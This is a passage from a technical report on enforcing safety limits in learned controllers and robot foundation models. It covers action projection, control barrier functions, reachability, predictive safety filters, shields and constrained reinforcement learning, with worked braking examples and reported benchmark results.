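In both cases, the difficulty is that many requests lead to the same command. In the steering example, (6, 4.5) and (8, 6) both become (4, 3), so they produce the same motion and the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the reward that will follow each command, and then adjust the policy towards commands with higher estimates. If the projection is part of the environment, an accurate critic gives (6, 4.5) and (8, 6) the same value, so its estimates do not move the policy back towards the disc. An inaccurate critic's estimates may still slope in a useful direction. If the projection is inside the policy, the critic receives only safe commands, but the projection's derivative causes a similar problem. Moving the request straight outwards or inwards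 does not change the output, so the derivative in that direction is exactly zero, however accurate the critic is.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same either way. For algorithms that choose commands at random and whose critic rates only states, even the individual training updates are identical. The two approaches differ for deterministic policies, which they trained with the TD3 algorithm on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering past obstacles, and running a battery and heat pump in a building. Each result covers seven training runs. The remedies in the last two columns penalise the distance between the requested and the corrected command, either in the reward or in the policy's training objective.

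| Task (mean return, higher is better) | In the environment | In the policy | In the environment, with penalty | In the policy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, projection in the policy did clearly worse than projection in the environment on the three harder tasks. With a remedy, it matched or beat projection in the environment, but training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long. The penalty columns show the best of four penalty strengths, and for projection in the policy also the better of two remedies, so they somewhat overstate how well the remedies work. Projection in the environment is the sensible starting point because it trains faster and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged.

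The number of interventions is a poor measure of success on its own. On the pendulum, the strongest penalty in the reward reduced interventions to zero, but the return fell from −11.5 to −45.5. On the quadrotor, the filter in the environment changed about 194 commands per episode without a penalty and 46 with the strongest one. A policy that needs that much correction has not learned the limit, so the filter must stay after training.

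### Command limits on robot foundation models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly applied these methods to vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. These models do not necessarily come with such limits. According to Gupta, the deployment script of the open model OpenVLA sends the network's output to the motors without checking any bounds.

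Training a policy on examples that respect the limits does not ensure that its commands will respect them. In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two robot foundation models, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, on four simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. They set the limits on joint position and on movement per step from the smallest and largest values in the demonstrations, so every demonstration satisfied them. After training, π0.5 stayed within the position limits in only 51% of steps, and Fast-WAM in only 23%. These limits were often much tighter than the robot's physical ones, so many of the violations were probably harmless, but they show that a policy's output can often fall outside the range of its training data.

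Every enforcement method that Ma and colleagues tested kept the commands within the limits at every step, as it should by construction, but the methods differed in how many tasks the robot completed. With position and speed limits together, Fast-WAM completed 83% of tasks without enforcement, 76% with projection, 82% with clipping after the model had finished, and 83% with ActSafeGuard, the paper's own method. Models like Fast-WAM build up a motion from random noise in a series of small updates. ActSafeGuard shortens any update that would cross a limit so that it stops exactly at the boundary. It also does this during training, so the model learns to work within the limits.

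For π0.5, Ma and colleagues also trained a version in which the learning algorithm ignored how the shortening depended on the model's output. Success on a shoe-placing task fell from 98% to 3%, although the commands still satisfied the limits at every step. On another task, with position limits only, success fell only from 97% to 95%. A compliance rate of 100% therefore does not show that the robot can still do its job, and a test report should give both the compliance rate and the success rate.

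In Gupta's experiments, also in simulation, contracts on three learned robot policies caught thousands of speed violations without a statistically significant drop in task success. However, one comparison had only 50 episodes per condition, and success there fell from 62% to 56%. The number of speed violations was a poor predictor of whether an episode would fail, scoring between 0.41 and 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. One policy failed in 38% of episodes, mostly through commands that were wrong for the task but looked physically valid, which command limits miss. Gupta describes the software as monitoring infrastructure and not a safety guarantee. In this report's terms, it enforces the bounds on commands, provided those bounds don't conflict, but only monitors the task.

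*LabGuard* (2026), which turns written laboratory rules into checks on a robot, caps each joint at 80% of its maximum speed and keeps the gripper inside a fixed box. It does not claim the guarantees of a full safety filter based on a plant model. A slower arm does less damage and gives people more time to react, but it can still hit a person or a glass flask inside the box.

Separately from its speed bounds, ROSClaw has an optional guard that blocks forward motion when a laser scanner detects an obstacle within 0.35 m. *WBAG* (2026), a collision filter for robot arms, uses the positions of the joints and obstacles. Once the robot grasps an object, the filter protects that object too. Otherwise, an arm that moves safely with an empty gripper might strike a shelf with the object it is carrying.

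## Enforcing limits on the state of the system

To enforce a limit on the state, such as the distance to the wall, a filter must work out which commands are admissible, and that depends on how the plant will move afterwards. Several kinds of filter do this. They all keep the plant inside an invariant set and differ mainly in how they find that set.

### The invariance argument

Let S be a set of states within the limits. S is invariant if, for every state x in S, at least one admissible command u keeps the next state f(x, u, w) in S for every disturbance w within the assumed bounds.

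The guarantee follows by induction. The plant starts in S. If it is in S at step k, a suitable command exists and the filter sends one, so the plant is in S at step k + 1. The plant therefore always stays in S and, because S lies within the limits, never breaks them. The argument does not depend on the policy, so it holds for a network with random parameters as well as for a well-trained one.

The vehicle's safe set is d ≥ v²/(2b), where b = 5 m/s² is the maximum braking. To check that this set is invariant, define the margin h = d − v²/(2b), which is the distance left over after an emergency stop. Substituting the equations for distance and speed gives the margin after one step of braking at u:

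h(k+1) = h(k) − (1 − u/b)·s

where s is the distance travelled during the step. A vehicle that doesn't brake loses a metre of margin for every metre it travels, and one that brakes at 2.5 m/s² loses half a metre. Full braking makes the bracket zero, so the margin stays the same. A vehicle that starts with h ≥ 0 can therefore keep h ≥ 0 forever, which proves that the set is invariant.

No larger set would work, because if h is negative, even full braking leaves it unchanged. Once the vehicle has stopped, h equals d, so d is negative and the vehicle has gone through the wall.

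A filter can use the formula directly. At 20 m/s and 41 m from the wall, the margin is 1 m. The vehicle will travel about 2 m in the next tenth of a second, so it must brake at a rate of at least about 2.5 m/s². The filter can apply this bound by projection or replacement, like any other limit on a command.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

When no formula for S is available, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the set numerically before the plant runs. The algorithm lays a grid over the possible states and marks every grid point that breaks a limit. It then works backwards in time, marking each point from which the worst disturbance can drive the system to an already marked point, whatever the command. When there are no more points to mark, the unmarked ones form the safe set.

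For the vehicle at 20 m/s, going back one second marks every distance below 17.5 m. Going back two seconds marks every distance below 30 m, and going back four seconds marks every distance below 40 m. Going back further does not change the boundary at this speed. If a downhill slope could cancel up to 0.5 m/s² of braking, the final boundary would be 44.4 m.

For each grid point, the algorithm also stores the smallest margin the plant will ever have if the controller responds as well as possible. During operation, the filter looks up this margin for the predicted next state. It passes the policy's command if the margin is non-negative and otherwise sends the safest command.

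This yields the largest safe set for the assumed dynamics, apart from grid error, but the grid quickly becomes too big as state variables are added. With 100 points per variable, the vehicle's two variables need 10,000 points and a plant with six variables needs a trillion. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) puts the practical limit at three or four state variables, while *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts it at six. Neural networks can approximate the stored values for larger plants, but the guarantee then depends on the approximation error.

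### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the stored table with a formula. It is a function h that is non-negative exactly on the safe set, together with a limit on how fast h may fall. In discrete time, Schoellig and colleagues give the condition as

h(f(x, u)) − h(x) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. If h(x) is non-negative, the condition keeps the next value at or above h(x) − α(h(x)), which is also non-negative, so the plant stays in the set. The filter projects the policy's request onto the set of commands that meet the condition, so it changes the request as little as possible.

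The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. If α(h) = γh, the vehicle may lose at most a fraction γ of its margin per step. At 20 m/s, a filter with γ = 1 intervenes only when the vehicle is closer than 42 m, where the next state would otherwise be unsafe. With γ = 0.1, it intervenes from 60 m. At 50 m, where the margin is 10 m, this second filter lets the vehicle lose only 1 m in the next step, which requires about 2.5 m/s² of braking. The stop is gentler, but the filter overrides the policy even though braking later would still have been safe.

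Most of the theory is in continuous time, where the condition becomes ḣ ≥ −α(h), with ḣ the rate of change of h. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace this condition to Nagumo's proof in the 1940s that, under mild conditions, a set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease anywhere on its boundary. In many plants, the state's rate of change depends linearly on the command u, so the condition is also linear in u. The filter then solves a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers handle quickly.

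Finding a valid h is the hard part, because in every state the filter will encounter, at least one admissible command must satisfy the condition. For the vehicle, the obvious candidate, h = d, fails because its rate of change, −v, doesn't contain the braking command. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, explain this with the limit's relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate the limited quantity before the command appears. A position limit has relative degree 1 if the robot's command sets its velocity and 2 if it sets its acceleration. A higher degree means that the controller has to act earlier.

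A rule that includes speed can also fail. In a cruise-control example, Ames and colleagues require the distance to the car ahead to be at least the speed times a fixed number of seconds. Suppose the number is two and the obstacle is a wall. Under full braking, the required distance shrinks by at most 10 m/s, while the actual distance shrinks at the vehicle's speed. A vehicle at exactly the required distance and moving faster than 10 m/s will therefore break the rule even if it brakes fully. At 30 m/s, the rule allows a distance of 60 m, but the vehicle needs 90 m to stop.

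Ames and colleagues describe two remedies. The first, an exponential barrier function, puts the condition on the second derivative. For the wall it requires u ≥ 2pv − p²d, where p is a positive constant that the designer chooses. With p = 0.5, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m from the wall, would have to brake at 7.5 m/s², which its brakes cannot deliver, although a steady 4 m/s² would be enough. The second remedy defines h as the smallest margin the plant would have during a chosen evasive manoeuvre if it began that manoeuvre now. With full braking as the manoeuvre, the vehicle is closest to the wall when it stops, so h = d − v²/(2b), which gives the correct set.

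### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter doesn't compute the large safe set in advance. At each step, it searches for a plan of T commands that begins as close as possible to the policy's command and ends in a small terminal set S_f, where a simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely:

minimise ‖u₀ − π(x)‖²

subject to x₀ = x, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) and g(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 0, …, T − 1, and x_T in S_f

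The filter sends only u₀ and plans again at the next step. For the vehicle, S_f could be "standing still in front of the wall".

Here the induction is over plans. If the filter has a plan now, it can construct one for the next step by dropping the first command and appending one from the terminal controller. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. The safe set is all states from which a plan exists, and the filter works without an explicit description of it.

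The plan must be long enough for the vehicle to stop within it. With steps of a tenth of a second, a 40-step plan is just long enough to stop from 20 m/s, but a 20-step plan can stop the vehicle only from 10 m/s or less. With the shorter plan, the filter would have to hold the vehicle to 10 m/s throughout, even with 100 m of clear road.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) adds two safeguards. If the solver finds no new plan, the filter follows the rest of the last valid one and then switches to the terminal controller. Because the model is uncertain, the filter also tightens the limits progressively along the plan, so that the real trajectory stays within the original limits with a chosen probability.

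Model predictive shielding is a variant that needs less computation. It simulates the policy acting for one more step and a fallback controller then taking over, instead of searching for a plan. If the simulated plant stays within its limits and reaches the terminal set, the filter passes the policy's command. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over immediately.

The safe states are now those from which this fallback controller can still prevent a violation, which form the recoverable set. If the fallback is full braking, that set is the same as before. A gentler fallback that brakes at 2.5 m/s² would need 80 m to stop the vehicle from 20 m/s, so the filter would intervene twice as far from the wall.

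### Shields for discrete models

If a plant has a finite number of states and commands, the designer can solve the problem exactly as a game on a graph. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a delivery drone on a map of square cells, some of which contain buildings. The drone chooses a direction, and then the wind, treated as an opponent, may push it into a neighbouring cell. A cell is dangerous if the wind can eventually force the drone into a building whatever the drone does. The algorithm works backwards from the buildings, as in reachability, and its running time grows linearly with the size of the graph. The shield then masks the unsafe directions or replaces them.

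Treating the wind as an opponent can make the shield too cautious, so designers also build shields that tolerate a small risk. One such shield allows a command if the probability of a crash within the next h steps stays below a threshold, assuming the safest possible behaviour after that command.

Limiting the risk of each decision does not bound the risk over a whole run. In one example from the article, the agent can use a risky command at most once in four steps if the total probability of failure is to stay below 0.1. The shield allows the command at every step, because it calculates the risk each time as if the agent will be careful from then on. A limit behind such a shield should therefore go into the register with a bound per decision, unless someone has calculated the probability for the whole run.

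### Cost and caution compared

The methods divide the work differently between design and operation.

| Method | Work before deployment | Work at each step | How cautious the filter is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | A value for every grid point, exponential in the number of state variables | A lookup | Least cautious, since it finds the largest safe set |
| Control barrier function | Finding h and proving it valid | A small optimisation | Usually a smaller set, and α may restrict it further |
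| Predictive safety filter | A small terminal set and its controller | Planning over the whole horizon | Depends on the horizon and the terminal set |
| Model predictive shielding | A fallback controller | One simulation | Depends on the fallback controller |
| Discrete shield | Solving a game on the model | A lookup | Exact for the model, but cautious if the environment is an opponent |

In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured this caution for three filters that rely on a fallback controller. In one simulated task, a robot had to travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback controller drove the robot into a side pocket. A barrier-function filter left the policy's command unchanged 28.8% of the time, and model predictive shielding did so 55.3% of the time.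 Both filters kept the robot safe, but the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal.

The third filter, gatekeeper, left the policy in control 87.5% of the time, and the robot reached its goal. Model predictive shielding checks only whether the fallback controller could take over after one more step, whereas gatekeeper checks many later switching times and accepts the latest from which the fallback could safely take over. This helps when safety is further ahead, such as at an exit that the robot is approaching but can't yet reach. It also makes the proof depend on a longer forecast. In this task, gatekeeper predicted the policy's behaviour for up to 10 seconds before the fallback manoeuvre began, and a real obstacle might well change course in that time.

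### What the proofs assume

Each proof assumes that the plant starts in the safe set, along with several other conditions. The next table shows what happens when one assumption fails at a time, with the vehicle at the edge of its safe set, 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s with full braking ordered.

| Assumption | How it fails | Speed at the wall | Distance that would have sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
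| The dynamics are correct | The brakes deliver 4 m/s² | 8.9 m/s | 50 m |
| The disturbance stays within its bounds | A slope cancels 0.5 m/s² of braking | 6.3 m/s | 44.4 m |
| The measured state is accurate | The wall is 1 m closer than measured | 3.2 m/s | 41 m |
| Commands arrive on time | Braking starts 0.1 s late | 4.5 m/s | 42 m |
| The solver returns in time | No command for 0.5 s | 10 m/s | 50 m |

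Allowing for the first four failures together takes about 60 m, 50% more than the ideal 40 m. Margins like these probably account for much of the caution in real filters.

The usual robustness result for barrier functions allows the plant to leave the original set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a plant with disturbances stays inside a relaxed version of that set. Ames and colleagues add that the filter drives the plant back if noise or modelling errors push it out. Exceeding the original limit may be acceptable for temperature, but the relaxed set around a wall includes positions inside the wall. The designer has to move the boundary inwards first so that the relaxed set is also safe.

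*Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) observes that predictive filters typically need the full state and don't handle partial measurements. For example, the filter for a policy that works from camera images needs an estimate of speed, even if the policy itself doesn't.

The timing assumption depends on the worst-case computing time, because the proof no longer holds if even one step overruns its interval. Kim and colleagues report average computing times of 1 to 11 milliseconds in the hallway, where the filter ran every 100 milliseconds, and 3 to 28 milliseconds in a driving task, where it ran every 50 milliseconds. These averages are below the intervals, but they don't show how long the slowest step took.

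A solver can also finish on time but fail to find a plan even when one exists. With nonlinear dynamics, the planning problem is usually non-convex, so the solver may stop at a solution that is only locally best or report that there is none. The controller can then use a stored plan, provided that the plant has followed the model closely enough for that plan to remain valid.

### Slack variables

An unexpected disturbance can push the plant out of the safe set, where a filter with hard limits has no answer. Many implementations therefore use the soft form of the limit, g(x, u) ≤ ε, and add two penalties on the slack variable ε ≥ 0 to the objective J:

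J + λ₁‖ε‖₁ + λ₂‖ε‖₂²

The first penalty grows in proportion to the violation and the second with its square. The limit can no longer prevent the solver from returning a command, but it is also no longer enforced, because the solver may break it to find a solution.

How often this matters depends on the weights. Suppose the vehicle must brake at 4 m/s² or more and the policy requests no braking. The softened filter minimises u² + λ₁ε + λ₂ε², subject to u ≥ 4 − ε. With λ₁ = 6 and λ₂ = 0, the best solution is u = 3. The filter breaks the limit although it could have met it, because braking harder would increase u² by more than it reduced the penalty. With λ₁ = 8 or more, the solution is exactly u = 4. With only a squared penalty (λ₁ = 0), u always stays below 4, reaching 3.6 when λ₂ = 9 and 3.96 when λ₂ = 99.

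In convex problems, the penalty is exact if λ₁ is at least the limit's Lagrange multiplier, so a violation occurs only if the hard problem has no solution. The multiplier is the rate at which the cost would fall if the designer relaxed the limit slightly, and it is 8 in the example. It changes with the state and the policy's request, so the designer needs a weight large enough for the worst case. In non-convex problems, the solver may return a solution with positive slack even when one with zero slack exists.

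Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2021 method first computes the smallest slack that makes the problem solvable, then finds the command closest to the policy's with that slack fixed, so the designer doesn't have to choose a weight. When the problem with hard limits has a solution, the slack is zero and the two filters send the same command. Wabersich and Zeilinger also tighten the limits along the plan and add a barrier function at its end, which lets them prove that the plant returns towards the safe set after a disturbance. Simple softening does not ensure this. However, the proof is of little use for a vehicle that is already 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, since it will crash before it can recover.

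The register should therefore list a softened limit as monitored, with non-zero slack as the alarm. The limit can count as enforced if someone has proved both that the slack is zero whenever the hard-constrained problem is solvable and that this problem stays solvable under the stated assumptions. The slack is then needed only if those assumptions fail.

Slack on goals other than safety is harmless. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) combines safety conditions and performance goals in a single optimisation. In this kind of controller, the slack belongs on the performance goal. For example, a car with adaptive cruise control may fall below the speed its driver selected, but the minimum following distance stays a hard limit.

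### The cost to performance

Critics object that filters make controllers perform worse and interfere with learning. The robot stuck in the hallway supports the first objection, as do the filters described in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020), which create new resting points. For instance, if a round obstacle stands exactly between a robot and its goal, the filter may cancel the robot's forward motion without adding any sideways motion, so the robot stops in front of the obstacle and stays there.

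A filter can also keep attempting a manoeuvre that has become impossible. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car that could park in any of four places. A filter that followed only the policy's preferred option never reached a parking place in the 50 runs where a wall blocked the preferred side. Their filter weighed all four options together, and the car parked without a collision in 98 or 99 of 100 runs, depending on the planning horizon. Half of those runs had the blocking wall.

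Jun and Joa also prove a bound on the reward lost to filtering, but it is too loose to settle the question. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts 1% less with every step of delay, the total can't exceed 100. In that case the bound still allows a loss of 1,400, even when the filter changes the policy's choices only slightly (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01) and no single command gains or loses more than 1.

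Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained behind a suitable filter can reach the same long-run reward as the best policy that never breaks the limits. The proof compares an agent that may request any command, with the filter correcting unsafe ones, to an agent that can choose only safe commands. If the filter passes every safe command and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one, the same commands can reach the plant in both cases, so the best achievable reward is the same.

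The conditions are strict. The safe set must be the largest invariant set, and every training episode must start inside it. The dynamics, rewards and filter must not change over time, and the rewards must be bounded. The same filter must run after deployment, and the learning algorithm must converge on ordinary problems of this kind.

The theorem does not cover a filter with extra margin. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² but the designer assumes 4, the vehicle must start braking at 50 m instead of 40, and training cannot recover the lost time. The barrier condition with γ = 0.1 also overrides some safe commands. Under the theorem, any performance lost to filtering therefore comes from the filter's excess caution. But that loss is measured against the best safe policy, and a policy allowed to break the limits could still perform better.

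The theorem covers the final result of learning but not its speed, and the complaint about distorted learning applies to speed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that a shield keeps the agent from wasting time on unsafe commands, but it can also slow exploration, and replacing a command can disrupt the link between the agent's choice and the reward it receives. In the article's task of flying a drone in wind, agents behind shields that tolerated a 3% or 5% risk learned faster and earned more reward than agents with no shield. The shield that tolerated no risk forced a long detour around a building and lowered the final reward.

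Oh and colleagues tested their result on a simulated car-like robot in two tasks, with five training runs per method. Before each command, one filter simulated the robot carrying it out and then switching to a learned fallback controller. The filter accepted the command only if the robot could come to a safe stop. No violations were recorded during training with this filter, and the final policies matched or beat those trained without a filter. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either of the unfiltered methods.

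The conditions were favourable because the first filter could use the simulator itself to predict the robot's motion. The fallback controller had also trained for two million steps beforehand, compared with 100,000 and 150,000 for the two tasks. The count of zero violations doesn't include that earlier training.

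## Constraints that are trained into the policy

A safety filter needs a plant model, which may be unavailable for a robot that works from camera images among household objects. Many designers instead train the policy to respect the limit. During training, the learning algorithm receives a cost whenever the policy breaks the limit, alongside the reward for the task. Nothing stops the policy from violating this trained-in constraint at run time, and the training problem usually allows some violations.

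### What a limit on the average permits

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds to the usual reinforcement learning problem a cost c(x, u), commonly 1 for a step that breaks the limit and 0 otherwise, and a budget d. As Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it, the policy should

maximise E[Σ γᵏ r(x(k), u(k))] subject to E[Σ γᵏ c(x(k), u(k))] ≤ d

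where r is the reward, E is the average over runs and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If there are several limits, each has its own cost and budget.

Because the budget limits only an average, violations can cluster in a few runs. Without discounting, a budget of 0.1 violating steps per episode allows one violating step in every ten episodes, or ten in a row in one episode out of a hundred. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, those ten steps add up to one second over the limit, which could matter for an overloaded motor. If a violation is a collision that ends the run, the same budget allows a crash in one run out of ten.

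Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts as 0.007, so a policy can commit one at that step in every run and stay within a discounted budget of 0.1. A designer who wants to limit the number of violations should use the undiscounted total.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these budgets with limits that must hold at every step, such as a robot's maximum torque, where a single violation can ruin the hardware. It describes such limits as hard to learn and notes that designers often enforce them with external mechanisms such as safety filters.

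### Penalties and multipliers

The simplest training method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximises r − λc. Choosing λ is difficult. Suppose the vehicle can brake early, which is always safe, or late, which saves time worth 1 unit of reward but causes a collision in the 20% of runs when the road is wet. If the penalty for a collision is λ, late braking earns 1 − 0.2λ more than early braking on average. The best policy therefore always brakes late when λ is below 5 and always brakes early when it is above 5, so no fixed penalty reliably produces a collision rate between 0 and 20%.

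Achiam and colleagues found a similarly abrupt change in the behavior of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a region narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1, it heavily violated this constraint. With a penalty of 5, it obeyed the constraint but never learned to earn any reward.

Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. The penalty becomes a multiplier, which the algorithm updates after each batch of runs:

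λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − d))

J is the average cost in the batch and α is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy's cost is over budget and falls while the cost is under budget.

In the braking example, suppose d = 0.1 and λ starts at zero. The policy brakes late at first, so J is 0.2. *SafeDojo* (2026), a training method for robot arms, uses α = 0.05. At that value, λ rises by 0.005 per update and takes 1,000 updates to reach 5. If each update uses 30 runs, the vehicle has crashed about 6,000 times by then. Once λ passes 5, the policy switches to early braking, J drops to zero and λ starts to fall. When λ falls below 5, the policy goes back to braking late. The best policy that keeps J within d brakes late in half of its runs, at random, which makes J exactly 0.1.

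Real training shows the same delay. In the circle task, the Lagrangian method roughly respected the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could follow. Achiam and colleagues also started the multiplier at 1,000 on a simpler robot, which kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the reward. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports that Lagrangian training often breaks the limits during training, because the best policy under the current multiplier may be unsafe. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the multiplier to an integral controller, which reacts to accumulated error and therefore responds slowly, a delay that would be a serious problem on a real plant.

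### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. Each update looks for the best policy near the current one whose predicted cost stays within the budget. "Near" means that the average divergence between the two policies' commands is at most δ, and the policies that satisfy this form the trust region. The prediction uses the states that the old policy visited, although the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. Achiam and colleagues prove how far this can push the new policy's cost over the budget:

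J(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one command and then returning to the old policy.

The bound is loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. The discounted cost cannot exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1, so the bound gives no guarantee in this case. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably stays within the budget, but they expected its steps to be too small for practical use.

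The theorem also assumes that the algorithm solves the update exactly, which is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters. The practical algorithm replaces the reward and the cost with straight-line approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one:

maximise gᵀΔθ subject to J + bᵀΔθ ≤ d and ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ

where Δθ is the change in the network's parameters, g and b are the gradients of the reward and the cost, and H describes how quickly the divergence grows. The algorithm estimates all of these from a batch of runs. It then shortens the step until the estimates satisfy the original constraints. If no step within the trust region meets the budget, it takes one that only reduces the cost, by which time the policy is already over the limit.

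Both the straight-line approximation and the sampling cause errors. Suppose the vehicle's policy starts full braking 42 m from the wall on average, with a normally distributed scatter of 1 m. The vehicle needs 40 m to stop, so it crashes in 2.3% of runs. A trust region of δ = 0.01 lets the average move by up to 0.14 m. If it moves that much closer to the wall, the straight-line approximation predicts a crash rate of 3.0%, but the actual rate would be 3.2%, because the risk grows faster as the margin shrinks. Sampling can cause larger errors. A policy with a crash rate of 3% has no crashes in a batch of 30 runs about 40% of the time, and such a batch suggests there is room to brake even later.

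Achiam and colleagues knew of these errors and, in most of their experiments, added a safety margin to the cost using a learned prediction of whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. With this margin, CPO kept the cost close to the limit in simulated tasks with robots that had up to 102 state variables.

### The benchmark record

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced a harder test, Safety Gym, and reported a different result. In each of Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks, one of three simulated robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The limit was 25 violating steps per 1,000-step episode. CPO failed to fully meet this limit on nearly all the tasks, which Ray and colleagues attribute to its approximation errors.

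They scored how far each method exceeded the budget, with 0 meaning within the budget and 1 meaning as far over it as PPO, a standard algorithm trained without constraints. CPO averaged 0.593, while two Lagrangian methods averaged 0.026 and 0.018. CPO earned 78% of PPO's reward, compared with 24% and 33% for the Lagrangian methods. On the four-legged robot, CPO scored 1.065, slightly worse than PPO. The Lagrangian version of PPO stayed close to the budget there but earned essentially no reward.

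The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to CPO because Ray and colleagues left out the learned safety margin, which had almost completely compensated for the approximation errors in the 2017 experiments. But the theorem's guarantee does not cover a method that needs an extra margin to meet its budget.

Lagrangian methods have exceeded their cost limits too. In *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), the Lagrangian version of PPO reached a cost of 54.91 on a simulated swimmer, against a limit of 24.5. On a four-legged robot, both CPO and another Lagrangian method significantly exceeded the limit. The paper proposes a competing algorithm, so the older ones may have been tuned less carefully, but the results show that no one family of methods reliably stays within its limits.

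Setting the budget to zero does not ensure that a trained policy avoids violations. A policy that met this budget would essentially never commit one, because the total cannot be negative, but *AutoCost* (2023) reports that trained policies oscillated around their limits rather than strictly meeting them. CPO reached zero violations only with a budget of −1, which is impossible to meet. This budget made CPO ignore the reward in its updates, and its performance fell significantly. Negative budgets did not help the Lagrangian version of PPO.

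### Robot foundation models

Since 2025, researchers have applied constrained training to vision-language-action models. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a Lagrangian method to train a household robot in simulation to find objects, pick them up, or do both. The constraints limited events such as repeated collisions in a corner, damage to fragile items and contact with a hot stove. Many of these limits would be very hard to write as a formula for a filter.

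Across the three tasks, constrained training reduced the cost by an average of 83.58% compared with training only for task success, and the success rate rose slightly. The cost per episode fell from 12.4 to 1.85 for finding objects, from 7.1 to 0.37 for picking them up, and from 43.4 to 8.1 for the combined task. The highest cost in any run fell to 1/35 of its previous level, although the formulation limits only the average cost.

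Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the unconstrained model's violations, or about 2.3 per episode for finding objects. The policy met this limit but still averaged 1.85 violations per episode. When they changed the colours, lighting and materials together, the average rose to 3.2, above the limit. The training scenes also mattered, as a policy trained with the same algorithm in simple one-room scenes, without the dangerous arrangements, averaged 5.0.

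Tayal and Nambi (2026) designed *ShieldVLA* to avoid constantly trading off reward against safety cost. They train a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current situation. Training improves only reward where the estimate is favourable and only safety elsewhere. Despite its name, the method has no shield at run time. The table gives the average safety cost per episode on four simulated tasks, each tested over 200 episodes. The last column counts only episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a violation.

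| Task | Cost, unconstrained | Cost, Zhang and colleagues' method | Cost, Tayal and Nambi's method | Success without violations, Tayal and Nambi's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, indoor navigation | 22.2 | 14.6 | 6.9 | 54% |
| Household robot, navigation | 13.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 68% |
| Household robot, fetching objects | 14.1 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 49% |
| Robot arm, reaching past an obstacle | 45.0 | 13.4 | 3.5 | 45% |

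Both methods greatly reduce violations compared with unconstrained training, but violations remain in every task. With different colours and lighting, the newer method's cost rose from 6.9 to 10.7 on the first task and fell from 1.4 to 0.8 on the second, changes that a test under the original conditions would not have predicted.

*SafeDojo* trains the robot in a learned video model, so its mistakes can happen in generated scenes. Its budget of 0.2 applies to the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities that a network predicts in a run, so meeting the budget does not directly limit real collisions. On the training level of a simulated benchmark with obstacles, its share of runs that succeeded without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than the best competing method's.

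*VLSA* (2025), which adds a separate safety layer to such models, criticizes constrained retraining for treating safety as a soft objective and having no explicit mechanism to enforce limits while the robot runs. The remaining violations support this criticism. The register lists all these limits as trained-in.

### When training is enough

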